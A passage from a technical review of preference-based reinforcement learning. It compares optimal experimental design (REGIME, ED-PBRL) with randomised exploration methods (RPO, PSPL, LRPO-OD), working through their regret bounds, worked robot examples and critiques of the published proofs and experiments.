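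The guarantee for the greedy choice follows from the determinant formula of the previous section. Let u₁, …, u_N be the uncertainties of the chosen pairs at the moment of choice. Each was the largest available at the time, and later queries can only reduce uncertainty. At the end, the uncertainty about any pair of policies is therefore at most the average of the u's. Each choice also adds log(1 + u²) to log det V, which can grow only by about d log(1 + N/d) in total. If the regularisation is strong enough to keep every u below 1, the average is at most

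√(2d log(1 + N/d)/N).

This matches the √(d/n) of an optimal design, apart from a constant and the logarithm. The paper multiplies this uncertainty by the error in the estimated weights to bound the suboptimality gap.

The number of labels needed for a gap of ε grows as κ²d²/ε², and it does not depend on the number of states. The full bound also contains the fifth power of the trajectory length, so nobody should use it to plan a budget. The number of trajectories does depend on the size of the environment. With |S| states and |A| actions, it is of order

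(|S|²|A|d + κ²d²)/ε².

An earlier algorithm by Pacchiano and colleagues needed that many labels as well. For a maze with 100 cells, four moves, ten features and κ = 22, the two terms in the bracket are 400,000 and 48,400. If the hidden constants are similar, Zhan and colleagues' algorithm needs about a ninth as many labels.

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues compare this result with a bound of κd³/ε² queries for their own randomised method, but the figure they quote for REGIME is a number of trajectories, not labels. In labels, REGIME's bound is κ/d times theirs, so the design approach has the better bound whenever κ is smaller than d, the number of features.

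That comparison leaves out computation. REGIME has to maximise the exploration bonus N times, which is the NP-hard step. Zhan and colleagues suggest gradient ascent on the parameters of the two policies, but give no guarantee that it finds the maximum. Their proof would still work with a somewhat inexact search, since one that always found at least half the maximum bonus would only double the final uncertainty. But gradient ascent can stop at a poor corner of the polytope, in which case the bound does not apply.

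The collection stage uses no reward information, so the learner can use the same trajectories to learn the preferences of many different people. However, some of those trajectories will give the learner information about choices between policies nobody would want.

Zhan and colleagues also study an easier kind of question, in which a person compares two actions in the same state, assuming perfect behaviour afterwards. One wrong action usually reduces total reward by much less than the largest difference between two whole trajectories. If total reward can differ by 10 between trajectories and one wrong action can reduce it by at most 1, κ falls from 22,000 to 5. The bound on the number of labels grows with κ², so it falls by a factor of about 19 million. The learner also needs to reach only one state for each question. However, people may not be able to judge an action as if perfect behaviour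 would follow.

### A version of the problem that computers can solve

*Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues, 2026) replaces the exploration bonus with an objective that has no misleading local optima. The goal is to learn one user's taste in images. The paper's system, ED-PBRL, uses K policies to build image prompts one phrase at a time. At each step, the user sees the K partial results and picks a favourite. For K = 2, the Bradley–Terry model describes this choice.

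They make the problem tractable in three steps. They describe each policy by its visitation distribution, so that the number of variables grows with the number of states and not with the number of trajectories. They assume that the user is equally likely to choose any option, which removes the unknown θ* and amounts to using V in place of H. And they average over the random outcomes of the policies, which gives the information from one choice as

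Σ d(s) φ(s)φ(s)ᵀ − m mᵀ.

Here d(s) is the share of visits to state s, averaged over the K policies, φ(s) is the state's feature vector, and m is the average feature vector under d. The expression is the covariance matrix of the features in the visited states. Covariance is concave in d, because the spread of a mixture of two distributions is at least the average of their spreads. So with a suitable criterion, such as A- or D-optimality, every local maximum is global.

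The Frank–Wolfe algorithm can now search over policies. At each step it calculates how much the objective would rise if the policies visited each state a little more often. It treats these increases as rewards, uses ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy, and mixes that policy into the current design. After n steps the distance from the optimum is of order 1/n. With about 5,000 phrases, the calculation took around ten minutes on one GPU.

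However, the formula overstates the information. Suppose there are two policies and one feature, which is 1 for a fast crossing and −1 for a slow one. If one policy is always fast and the other always slow, every comparison has a feature difference of 2 or −2. If each policy is instead fast or slow at random with equal probability, the learner gains nothing from the half of comparisons in which both speeds are the same. The second design is half as informative, but the formula gives both the same value because the average visits are the same. The proof wrongly treats each option as independent of itself. A correct formula would subtract 1/K of the average covariance within the policies, and would not be concave in general.

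The formula overstates the information by at most a factor of K/(K − 1), which is 2 for pairs and 4/3 for four options. Under A-optimality, its best design therefore has at least half the information of the correct formula's best design when K is 2, and at least three quarters when K is 4. But the formula does not reward the policies for differing from one another. The algorithm as printed starts all K policies at the same point and gives them identical updates, so they stay identical unless it breaks ties differently for different policies.

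A second version of ED-PBRL avoids the mistake by calculating the information from the prompts actually produced. It trains four copies of GPT-2, a small language model, to write the prompts, and the four copies end up writing clearly different kinds of prompts. The objective is no longer concave, so training is not guaranteed to find the best design.

The main experiment used GPT-4.1-mini in place of a person. For each of ten styles, such as noir or watercolour, it repeatedly chose the closest match among four images. After 50 rounds of six choices, the reward model predicted 60.4% of further choices with designed queries and 51.1% with random ones, compared with 25% for guessing. Designed queries did better for seven styles, but the differences ranged from a gain of 28 percentage points for cyberpunk to a loss of 23 for forest, so the average gain of 9.4 points has a standard error of about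 5. Schacht and colleagues also appear to have tested each method on queries it had generated itself. If designed queries show images that differ more, the choices may simply be easier to predict.

They also simulated three users with known reward weights, and the designed queries recovered those weights more accurately than random ones. Their bound on the estimation error does not cover these simulations, because it requires θ* to have length at most 1/√λ, which is 0.1 for the λ = 100 they used, and they describe the simulated weights as having length 1. The only human evidence is a preliminary study that produced sample images from one participant's preferences.

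### When design is enough

A learner does not need randomised exploration if it knows the environment's dynamics, can calculate visitation distributions, and can show poor options without harm. Building image prompts from a fixed vocabulary and navigating a small simulated maze both meet these conditions. If the dynamics are unknown but trajectories are easy to collect, the learner could build a model as REGIME does and then optimise a concave objective like that of ED-PBRL. This would avoid the NP-hard step, but neither paper analyses how errors in the model would affect the design.

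A robot in a large, unfamiliar building may be unable to learn an accurate model for every policy. None of these designs keeps regret low, either.

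## How does randomised exploration choose comparisons?

Searching for the most informative pair of policies is NP-hard. Randomised exploration avoids this search by drawing a reward function at random and finding the best policy for it, which is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. William Thompson proposed acting on random draws in 1933 as a way to choose between options with unknown success rates.

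Randomised exploration needs a small change to choose comparisons, because each draw produces one policy and a query needs two. The algorithm in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) makes two independent draws in each round. Randomized Preference Optimization (RPO), from Schlaginhaufen and colleagues, makes one draw and reuses the policy from the previous round.

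### One round of RPO

In each round, the RPO learner does the following:

1. It fits θ̂ to all the answers so far by maximum likelihood.
2. It draws a reward parameter θ̃ from the Gaussian distribution N(αθ̂, β²V⁻¹), where α is either 0 or 1.
3. It calls the RL oracle to find a nearly optimal policy for θ̃.
4. It runs this policy and the previous round's policy once each, and asks a person which trajectory is better.
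5. It adds x xᵀ to V, where x is the feature difference between the two trajectories.

Along an eigenvector of V with eigenvalue v, the draws have a standard deviation of β/√v, which is also the half-width of the confidence ellipsoid in that direction.

Suppose the robot with the tray has a fair amount of information about speed but little about clearance, so that V has 5 and 1 on its diagonal. Its estimate is θ̂ = (1, 0), and β and α are both 1. It can follow a quick policy with features (1, 0) or a careful one with features (0, 1), which have estimated values of 1 and 0. The robot draws a weight on speed from a distribution with mean 1 and variance 1/5, and a weight on clearance from one with mean 0 and variance 1. It tries the careful policy whenever the clearance weight is larger. The clearance weight minus the speed weight has mean −1 and variance 1.2, so this happens with probability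 0.18.

Suppose the robot gets ten more answers about pairs that differ by one unit of clearance, such as Ideal and A, and its estimate stays the same. The variance of the weight on clearance falls to 1/11, and the probability of trying the careful policy falls to 0.03. Ten direct comparisons of the two policies would reduce that probability to 0.0005, because they measure the trade-off that determines which policy is better.

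An optimistic learner's behaviour would change more abruptly. If its last policy was the quick one, it would always try the careful policy next, because some weights in the ellipsoid make the careful policy slightly better. After the ten answers about clearance, the ellipsoid no longer contains any such weights, so with β still at 1 the learner would never try the careful policy again.

### With and without the estimate

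Setting α = 1 centres the draws on the estimate to keep regret low, while α = 0 centres them on zero for pure exploration. The table shows how often each version would produce each of the four crossings from earlier, using the same V and β and assuming the estimate is exactly right, θ̂ = (1, 1).

| Crossing | Reward | α = 1 | α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 5 | 83% | 25% |
| A | 4 | 15% | 12% |
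| B | 3 | 1% | 25% |
| C | 1 | 1% | 38% |

With α = 0, the robot chooses the worst crossing most often, and its average loss is 2.1 instead of 0.2, but it shows people more informative pairs. If V stays fixed between two successive draws, xᵀV⁻¹x averages 2.1 for the resulting pair, compared with 0.36 for α = 1.

The α = 0 version's draws depend only on V, so people's answers do not affect which policies it tries. The learner could therefore collect all its trajectory pairs before anyone answered a question, as REGIME does, although Schlaginhaufen and colleagues describe a query in every round. The value of β makes no difference to this version either, because multiplying a reward function by a positive number does not change which policy is best.

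At the end, the α = 0 learner averages the estimates θ̂ from all the rounds and calls the oracle once more to get a policy for the average. Averaging suits the proof, which adds up the uncertainty over all rounds, but it gives the first estimates, based on very few answers, as much weight as the last. In Schlaginhaufen and colleagues' experiments with a simulated cart that balances a pole, the α = 0 learner earned little reward during training, but its final policy was competitive with one trained on the true reward.

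### Which policy to compare with

The other policy in each comparison, called the comparator, affects both what the learner finds out and how much regret it incurs. For the quick and careful policies, the next table shows the share of rounds in which people see one trajectory from each, and the average regret per round. The figures use α = 1 and the original V and θ̂, and assume that the better policy is worth one unit more.

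| Comparator | Rounds with both policies | Regret if quick is better | Regret if careful is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous policy, or a second draw | 30% | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Best policy under the estimate (quick) | 18% | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Always the careful policy | 82% | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| The new policy again | 0% | 0.18 | 0.82 |

Comparing two trajectories from the new policy gives the learner information only if they differ. Wu and Sun point out that some well-known methods draw both trajectories from one policy, and that the two become more alike as the policy becomes deterministic. They recommend pairing a trajectory from the latest policy with one from an older policy.

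A fixed comparator gives the most information in this example. But if it is the worse policy, it adds half a unit of regret every round, however much the learner has found out, so the total regret grows linearly. When the comparator is the previous policy, as in RPO and in Wu and Sun's algorithm, every policy appears twice, once as the new policy and once as the comparator, so the total regret is the regret of the new policies plus at most a constant for the first comparator. Using a second independent draw as the comparator has much the same effect, but it needs another call to the RL oracle every round.

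Comparing with the best policy under the estimate leads to less regret when the estimate is right and more when it is wrong. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues use this comparator in a batch version of their algorithm, where the estimate stays fixed for many rounds, so the learner computes the policy only once per batch.

### Why random draws are enough

Let Δ(θ) be the largest advantage that any policy has over the comparator when the reward weights are θ. An optimistic learner looks for the θ in the confidence ellipsoid that maximises Δ(θ). This θ is hard to find, but if the true θ* is in the ellipsoid, as it very probably is, the maximum is at least Δ(θ*), so the learner doesn't underestimate how much it could gain.

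RPO doesn't look for it. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues prove instead that a single draw θ̃ does at least as well as the maximum with probability at least

1/(4√(eπ)) ≈ 0.086,

in every round and for any number of features. (For α = 0, the same holds with the ellipsoid moved to the origin.)

The argument comes from a 2017 analysis of Thompson sampling by Marc Abeille and Alessandro Lazaric. Rescaling the space turns the ellipsoid into a ball of radius 1 and the draw into a standard Gaussian around its centre. Δ is convex, because it is a maximum of linear functions, so it reaches its largest value over the ball at some point z on the surface. A convex function never falls below its tangent plane, and the tangent plane at z cannot slope downwards in the direction of z, or some other point in the ball would have a larger Δ. Every draw that goes at least a distance of 1 in the direction of z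 therefore has a Δ at least as large as the maximum over the ball. A draw goes that far with probability 0.159, and 0.086 is a convenient lower bound on this. For the quick and careful policies, the probability of an optimistic draw is exactly 0.159, whichever is the comparator.

To see how occasional optimism limits regret, let π be the new policy and π′ the comparator. Apart from a small error by the oracle, the new policy's loss is

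[Δ(θ*) − Δ(θ̃)] + (θ̃ − θ*) · (φ(π) − φ(π′)).

The term on the right is the error in the predicted reward difference between the two policies. It can be large only if the learner is very uncertain about this pair. People are about to compare this same pair, so the learner finds out a lot in any round with a large error, and there cannot be many such rounds.

The term in brackets is at most zero when the draw is optimistic. Otherwise, the proof bounds it by the average uncertainty over the optimistic draws. At least 8.6% of all draws are optimistic, so that average is at most about twelve times the average over all draws. Being optimistic only some of the time therefore loosens the bound by a constant factor, and the learner never has to solve the hard optimisation problem.

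For α = 1, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues' Theorem 3.4 gives a total regret after T rounds of order

√(κ d³ T log³(dT/δ))

with probability at least 1 − δ. For α = 0, Theorem 3.5 gives a suboptimality gap of order

√(κ d³ log³(dT/δ)/T),

so a gap of ε takes about κd³/ε² queries, ignoring logarithms. They believe this to be the first guarantee for the final policy of a randomised learner in reinforcement learning of any kind, with or without preferences.

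The constants in the proof's explicit regret bound are very large. With ten features, reward differences of at most 1, λ = 1 and 95% confidence, the bound stays above the worst possible regret for more than a trillion rounds.

Wu and Sun's earlier bound was of order d³√(κT), which is a thousand times larger than RPO's for d = 100 if the constants are similar. This comparison overstates RPO's advantage, because Wu and Sun's learner also has to learn how the environment works during the same T rounds. It therefore adds random noise to its estimates of future value as well as to the reward. RPO leaves learning about the environment to the oracle. Any trajectories the oracle runs while training a policy don't count as rounds or add to the regret, but on a physical robot they could easily cause most of the damage.

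### The extra √d

In linear bandits, where the learner sees noisy numerical rewards, optimistic algorithms have regret of order d√T. The standard bound for Thompson sampling is d^(3/2)√T, and RPO's bound has the same extra factor of √d. With 100 features, this factor makes the regret bound ten times larger, and guaranteeing the same gap takes a hundred times as many queries.

The factor comes from how widely the learner spreads its draws. In a linear bandit with noise of variance 1, a Bayesian would draw θ̃ from the posterior distribution, whose standard deviation in any direction x is about √(xᵀV⁻¹x). The estimation error is about √d standard deviations long, because all d directions contribute to it. Hamidi and Bayati (2020), in *On Worst-case Regret of Linear Thompson Sampling*, consider an error that points along the best option's features, making that option look √d standard deviations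 worse than it is. A posterior draw also lands about √d standard deviations from the estimate, but in a random direction, so it typically changes the best option's value by only one. With 100 features, a draw would have to move ten standard deviations in one particular direction to offset the error, which happens about once in 10²³ draws.

The large β in RPO spreads the draws √d times more widely, which makes optimism likely again. But it also puts every draw √d times further from the estimate, and the regret bound grows by the same factor.

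Hamidi and Bayati show that the bad case can occur even without an opponent who knows the learner's mistakes. In their example, the learner observes 2d unknown values, arranged in pairs, then observes again whichever value in each pair its draw favours. If the noise is smaller than the learner assumes, each pair ends up slightly biased, and the biases add up over the d pairs. From then on, the learner chooses between an option worth nothing and one that combines all the values. With constant probability, the combined option is better but looks far worse. The learner then chooses the worthless option, which reveals nothing, and can keep choosing it for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with d.

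A similar trap exists in preference learning. A learner with narrow draws that wrongly settles on the quick policy will compare that policy with itself round after round, and if the policy's crossings never vary, the learner gains no information from the answers.

Narrow draws work well on average if the learner's assumptions about the noise and the prior are correct. Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy proved in 2014 that the regret of Thompson sampling, averaged over problems drawn from the prior, is then of order d√T, up to logarithms. A guarantee that holds for every problem requires wider draws.

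Jaiswal, Pati and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior Tempering Explains Variance Inflation in Linear and Generalized Linear Thompson Sampling*, interpret the wider draws as the result of deliberately giving the data less weight. The learner raises the likelihood of its observations to the power 1/d, so with ten features, ten observations count as one. They prove an upper bound of order d^(3/2)√T log T for this learner and a lower bound of order d^(3/2)√T. The extra √d therefore comes from the wider draws themselves, and a better proof could not remove it.

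More reliable optimism doesn't remove it either, at least in the existing proofs. In *Randomized Exploration for Linear Bandits via Absolute Perturbations*, Kitamura, Liu and Szepesvári (2026) have the learner call its optimisation oracle twice, once with the random perturbation and once with its negative, and keep the more promising result. On average this learner is at least as optimistic as a standard optimistic algorithm, which makes the proof much shorter, but the bound is still of order d^(3/2)√T. The learner chooses its option after seeing the noise, so it tends to pick one that the noise makes look better, and it can be too optimistic.

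In *When and why randomised exploration works (in linear bandits)*, Abeille, Janz and Pike-Burke (2025) found a case where narrow draws are enough. They proved a bound of order d√T log T for unmodified Thompson sampling when the available options form a smooth, rounded set, such as a ball. Suppose the robot could choose any combination of speed and clearance on a circle. Almost every draw would then change its crossing a little, so it would keep learning about both weights. These small changes would lose little reward, since a crossing 0.1 radians from the best one loses only 0.5%. Their proof does not depend on optimism, because a pessimistic draw also shrinks the confidence ellipsoid and so reduces later regret. The older proofs leave out this benefit.

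Schlaginhaufen and colleagues note that these assumptions do not directly apply to preference-based reinforcement learning. In an environment with finitely many states and actions, the average features of all policies form a polytope, so a small change in θ̃ usually leaves the best policy unchanged, as with the quick and careful policies. Abeille and colleagues say it is an open problem which sets of options allow the better rate.

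Researchers tend to set the width by hand. Even with two features, κ = 5 and 95% confidence, the theoretical formula makes β larger than 5, and the robot would then try the careful policy more than 40% of the time. In their experiments, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues used β = 0.01 + max(1, log t), a choice their theorems do not cover. This β does not depend on κ or d, and it reaches 3.4 by the thirtieth and last round.

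### Starting from old answers

RPO starts with no data, but developers often have old comparisons, some from unreliable annotators. In *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025) use Thompson sampling to choose which new comparisons to add. Their algorithm, Posterior Sampling for Preference Learning (PSPL), is designed to learn a good final policy.

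PSPL describes the rater by two numbers, decisiveness and knowledge. Decisiveness multiplies the reward difference inside the logistic function. A rater with decisiveness 0 chooses either trajectory with equal probability, and a very decisive one almost always chooses the trajectory they believe to be better. Knowledge determines how close the rater's own reward weights are to the true ones. With knowledge λ (unrelated to the constant in V), the error in each weight has a standard deviation of 1/λ. Crossing A's true reward is one unit higher than crossing B's, but a rater with knowledge 1 has a 33% chance of holding weights that favour B. At knowledge 10, the chance is negligible. A rater whose weights favour B will be consistently wrong about this pair, so asking them again does not help.

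The learner starts with a prior distribution over the reward weights and the environment's dynamics, and updates it with the old answers. In each round it independently draws two pairs from the current distribution, each a reward function and a model of the environment. It computes the best policy for each pair, runs both policies, has the rater compare the trajectories and updates the distribution with the result. At the end it returns the best policy for the most probable reward function and model.

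Agnihotri and colleagues based PSPL's two draws on top-two Thompson sampling, a method for finding the best arm of a bandit, which redraws until the second arm differs from the first. PSPL has no such step, so as its posterior narrows, it will increasingly often compare two copies of the same policy. RPO with α = 0 avoids this because its draws never converge to a single estimate.

For S states, A actions, trajectories of length H and K new comparisons, Agnihotri and colleagues bound the suboptimality gap by a quantity of order

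√(δ₂ S²AH³/K),

up to logarithms. Here δ₂ limits the probability that a policy built from the old data alone is poor, and it shrinks exponentially with the number of old answers.

This result seems implausibly strong. With 100 old answers and the lowest error rate the formula allows, √δ₂ is about five in a million, whatever the size of the environment. A hundred yes-or-no answers cannot contain that much information about the rewards in thousands of states. The formula also doesn't measure which trajectories the old data covers, so a hundred answers about one pair would count as much as a hundred about different pairs. The printed bound on the rater's error rate also goes down when the rater knows less, which suggests a sign error. The 1/√K rate for new comparisons is plausible, but the theorem is weak evidence for the value of old data.

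The experiments are more useful. They approximate posterior draws, because the logistic model does not allow exact ones. The learner ignores each old answer with probability 0.4 and each new one with probability 0.25, adds random noise to the prior, and fits the reward weights and dynamics to what remains. It repeats this with new random choices to get its second draw. Weights that depend on only a few answers change most from one fit to the next, so the fits vary roughly as posterior draws would.

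Agnihotri and colleagues tested this version on two small standard problems, with only five runs for each result. In RiverSwim, an agent must swim against a current to reach the largest reward, and in MountainCar, an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. With 1,000 old comparisons from a rater of decisiveness 10 and knowledge 50, PSPL had lower regret than both Dueling Posterior Sampling and an optimistic algorithm called LPbRL. LPbRL received none of the old comparisons because it cannot use them, so the result against Dueling Posterior Sampling, which did receive them, is the fairer test. PSPL's regret also fell as the rater became more knowledgeable or more decisive, and as the old dataset grew.

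PSPL requires values for the rater's decisiveness and knowledge, which it would have to estimate in practice. *Online Bandit Learning with Offline Preference Data for Improved RLHF* (2024), by the same researchers, tested an earlier version for bandits with wrong values for either quality. The algorithm's performance declined as the values got further from the truth, but it still did better than the alternatives tested. It also did better than them when the rater always chose the option with the higher score, contrary to the algorithm's model of the rater.

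Finally, they applied PSPL to Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of more than 500,000 human choices between pairs of generated images. They treated the steps that produce each image as a trajectory. For the example prompts in the paper, PSPL's images scored higher than those from Dueling Posterior Sampling. The scores came from an estimated reward function, so they do not show whether people would prefer PSPL's images.

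## How can randomised exploration and D-optimal selection be combined?

RPO requires a person to compare two trajectories in every round, even when they are nearly identical, and can't continue until the person answers. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues present a second algorithm that avoids much of this waste, Lazy Randomized Preference Optimization with Optimal Design (LRPO-OD). It uses random draws to determine which trajectories the learner produces, and a D-optimal design to choose which of them people compare. Because the design selects only from trajectory pairs that already exist, it avoids the NP-hard step of searching over policies.

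### One batch

The learner keeps two matrices. V contains the pairs that people have compared, as before. W contains those pairs and also the ones that the learner has collected but not yet asked about. A batch goes as follows:

1. The learner calls the RL oracle to find the best policy under its current estimate θ̂. This policy is the comparator for the whole batch.
2. In each round, it draws a reward parameter θ̃ from N(θ̂, β²V⁻¹), finds the best policy for θ̃, and runs that policy and the comparator once each.
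3. It stores the two trajectories as a pair and adds x xᵀ to W. Nobody has answered anything yet, so θ̂ and V stay the same.
4. When det W exceeds 1 + C times its value at the end of the previous batch, the learner stops collecting. C is a positive constant that the user sets.
5. Starting from V, the learner repeatedly selects the stored pair that raises the determinant most. It may select the same pair again. It stops as soon as det V reaches det W, the value it would have had after one query on every stored pair.
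6. Annotators answer the selected queries, all at the same time if there are enough annotators. The learner refits θ̂, discards the pairs it did not select and begins the next batch.

In the robot example from the previous section, V has 5 and 1 on its diagonal, the estimate θ̂ = (1, 1) is correct, and β = 1. Let C = 1. The comparator is Ideal, and five draws out of six also lead to Ideal, so most rounds produce two identical crossings and leave W unchanged. Most of the other draws lead to crossing A. The first pair of Ideal and A raises det W from 5 to 10, which is exactly double and so does not end the batch. The next raises it to 15, which does. A batch lasts about eleven rounds on average and typically ends with two queries comparing Ideal and A, whereas RPO would have asked a query in every round.

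In this example, the much simpler rule of never asking about two identical trajectories would save just as many queries. Real trajectories almost always differ a little, though, so the learner needs a way to decide which differences are worth asking about.

LRPO-OD calls the oracle once per round and once more per batch, which is slightly more often than RPO, so it does not reduce the amount of reinforcement learning. But all the draws in a batch come from the same distribution, so a developer with enough computers could train the policies in parallel too.

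### Waiting for the determinant to grow

Step 4 is a lazy update, a device that Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori, Dávid Pál and Csaba Szepesvári used for linear bandits in 2011. During a batch, the learner draws from a distribution that ignores everything it has collected since the last stop. The determinant limits how much this matters. Because W is V plus some further terms x xᵀ, every feature difference x satisfies

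xᵀV⁻¹x ≤ (det W / det V) · xᵀW⁻¹x.

As long as det W is at most (1 + C) det V, the learner's uncertainty about any pair is therefore at most √(1 + C) times what it would be if people had already compared every stored pair. For C = 1, the uncertainty is at most about 41% higher.

The same rule keeps the number of batches small. At the start, det W is λ^d, and it grows by more than a factor of 1 + C between one stop and the next. If no feature difference is longer than R, then after T rounds the eigenvalues of W add up to at most λd + TR². Their product is largest when they are all equal, so det W is at most (λ + TR²/d)^d. The number of batches therefore cannot exceed

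d/log(1 + C) · log(1 + TR²/(λd)).

For ten features, R = 1, λ close to 1 and 10,000 rounds, this allows at most 99 batches for C = 1 and 30 for C = 9. Annotators would then be called on once per batch instead of 10,000 times. However, the regret bound is 2.2 times as high for C = 9 as for C = 1.

Batches also get longer as the data accumulates. If the queries so far cover all d directions about equally, det W is roughly proportional to the dth power of their number, so doubling it takes 2^(1/d) times as many queries. With ten features, a learner that has a thousand labelled pairs would collect about 72 more, an increase of 7%, before asking for labels. With a hundred features, it would collect only seven. Lazy updates therefore save less waiting when there are many features, unless the user chooses a much larger C.

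Schlaginhaufen and colleagues believe LRPO-OD is the first online preference-based reinforcement learning method that lets annotators work in parallel, "even in settings as simple as dueling bandits". This is not quite right for dueling bandits, since Arpit Agarwal, Rohan Ghuge and Viswanath Nagarajan published *Batched Dueling Bandits* in 2022.

### Fewer queries means repeated queries

Step 5 uses the greedy procedure from the section on D-optimal design. A small example shows how its stopping rule saves queries.

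Suppose V is the identity and the learner has stored ten pairs. Two have the long feature differences (2, 0) and (0, 2). Four have the short difference (0.2, 0), and the other four have (0, 0.2). Labelling all ten would put 1 + 4 + 4 × 0.04 = 5.16 in each diagonal entry, so the target is 5.16², or 26.6. Greedy selection proceeds like this:

| Query | Feature difference | det V afterwards |
|---|---|---|
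| 1 | (2, 0) | 5 |
| 2 | (0, 2) | 25 |
| 3 | (2, 0) again | 45 |

The learner stops after three queries instead of ten. A batch like this can arise with C = 9, for example, if the two long pairs arrive last. With C = 1, the learner would stop collecting when the first long pair arrived, query it twice, and then collect the other long pair and query it once. It would make the same three queries in two batches.

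A repeat like this is unavoidable whenever LRPO-OD asks fewer questions than there are pairs with a non-zero feature difference. Suppose a learner had selected only distinct pairs and left out some whose feature difference x is non-zero. Adding x xᵀ for each omitted pair would turn its V into W, and each addition with a non-zero x would raise the determinant. The determinant of V is therefore still below the target, so the learner has to continue.

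In the example, the eight short pairs together would raise the determinant by only 6.5%, from 25 to 26.6. Since the target includes them, the learner has to make up for their contribution, and the most efficient way is to ask about a long pair again. Under the Bradley–Terry model, with independent answers, the second answer is new evidence. This is less clear with real people, especially if the same annotator sees the pair twice.

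The repeated pair also has to be stored as a separate entry. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues write the selection as a union of sets, and a programmer who took this literally would add the pair to V twice but send it to annotators only once, which would make the learner too confident. Their optimisation problem gives each pair a count, so they clearly intend two separate labels.

A slightly lower target would make most of these repeats unnecessary. If the learner stopped at 90% of det W, it would ask about each long pair once and finish with a determinant of 25. Its confidence ellipsoid would have 3% more volume than if people had labelled all ten pairs. If each batch ends once det W exceeds twice det V, a 90% target also adds only about 9% to the regret bound. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues do not consider this variant, but it seems better suited to annotators who give the same answer every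 time.

### What the theorem guarantees

Theorem 4.1 gives LRPO-OD a total regret of order

√((1 + C) κ d³ T log³(dT/δ))

after T rounds, with probability at least 1 − δ, for any C > 0 and λ > 1. This is the bound for RPO multiplied by √(1 + C). The greedy selection adds a constant factor of 1/(1 − 1/e), or about 1.6, so for C = 1 the main term is a little more than twice as large as RPO's. The theorem also gives the logarithmic limit on the number of batches, and so an average batch of order T/(d log T) rounds.

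The theorem does not bound the number of queries below T, the number of rounds. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Ayush Sekhari and others that, in the worst case, a learner needs a number of queries proportional to T to achieve regret of order √T. The design can therefore greatly reduce the number of queries only on favourable problems, and the evidence that it does so comes from experiments. The theorem also covers only regret, with draws centred on the estimate. The experiments include a version of LRPO-OD for pure exploration, for which there is no theorem.

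Two details of the proof need repair, though neither changes the main conclusion. In an appendix, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues give a slightly lower limit on the number of batches, with log(1 + C) replaced by log(1.58(1 + C)). They assume in Lemma D.1 that greedy selection makes det V at least 1.58 times as large as det W. This is false for a batch with only one pair, because the learner queries that pair once and stops with det V equal to det W. The number comes from a guarantee that greedy selection achieves at least 63% of the best possible log det V, but they invert the fraction and drop the logarithm. The limit in Theorem 4.1 still holds because it follows directly from the rule for ending a batch, as shown above.

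Greedy selection can also fall short of its target. Suppose V is the identity, C = 2, and the three stored pairs have feature differences (0.7, 0.7), (0.8, 0) and (0, 0.8). Labelling each pair once gives a determinant of 4.30. The greedy learner starts with (0.7, 0.7), the longest, and then repeats it because that increases the determinant slightly more than either of the others would. Its third query is one of the two remaining pairs, which brings the determinant to only 4.23. The loop as printed allows one more query than there are pairs, so the learner would make a fourth query, one more than it needed to label every pair once.

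This matters for the regret bound because the argument about outdated draws needs det W to stay within a factor of 1 + C of det V. In the main text, a batch ends when det W exceeds 1 + C times its value at the last stop, but in the appendix it ends when det W exceeds 1 + C times det V. After the ten-pair batch with C = 9, the next batch would end at a determinant of 266 under the main text's rule and 450 under the appendix's, because greedy selection had overshot its target. If selection falls short instead, the main text's rule lets det W grow beyond 1 + C times det V.

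Labelling every stored pair once would fix this whenever greedy selection leaves det V below det W. Then det V would be at least det W at every stop, the learner would never ask more questions than RPO, and the regret bound would hold even without the factor of 1.6.

### The cart and the pole

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested the algorithms on Cartpole, the pole-balancing task from the previous section, using Nvidia's robot simulator Isaac Lab. They compared RPO, LRPO-OD and LRPO, which has the lazy updates but labels every stored pair. Each learner ran for 30 rounds, and they repeated the experiment with 10 random seeds. In place of the RL oracle, they ran 30 steps of PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, in every round. They set both C and λ to 1.

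Each round used five trajectories from each of the two policies, giving five pairs, to make the reward estimates less noisy. A learner that requests a label for every pair therefore asks at most 150 questions. A program, rather than human annotators, generated the answers from the task's built-in reward function.

All three learners performed about as well as PPO trained on the true reward. LRPO-OD reached the highest reward and used significantly fewer queries than the other two. The pure-exploration versions produced similarly good final policies, and LRPO-OD again needed the fewest queries.

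This is good evidence that LRPO-OD works on an easy task and that 150 comparisons are more than the task needs. It is weaker evidence for D-optimal selection, because the comparison doesn't include a learner that asks about the same number of randomly chosen pairs. If 40 randomly chosen pairs were enough to learn to balance the pole, that learner would have done just as well. Some of the lazy learners' savings in queries are also unrelated to design, because the algorithm as printed never asks about the pairs it collects after its last stop.

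It would also help to know how the program answered repeated questions, which Schlaginhaufen and colleagues do not specify in their description of the experiment. If it drew each answer at random from the Bradley–Terry model, a repeat gave the learner new information. If it always chose the trajectory with the higher reward, a repeat produced the same answer, and LRPO-OD did well despite its repeats.

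They contrast the 150 comparisons with the 4,915,200 reward values that PPO received when it trained on the true reward. However, a simulator generates those values automatically, and the preference learners needed more simulation in exchange for less feedback. PPO trained on the true reward for 50 steps, each with 24 time steps in 4,096 parallel simulations. The preference learners ran 30 PPO steps in each of 30 rounds, or 900 in total. If each step used the same amount of data, they needed 18 times as much simulated experience. All of this took less than three minutes on one computer with a good graphics card, but it would be infeasible on a physical cart.

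### Design as a warm-up

In LRPO-OD, the design only selects from the trajectories the robot produces. It cannot make the robot produce a more informative crossing, and the trajectories it rejects still add to the regret. In the example with the four crossings, every pair includes Ideal as long as the estimate is right, so people never compare A with B, the pair that D-optimality ranks highest when it uses Fisher information. Other combinations let the design influence what the learner does.

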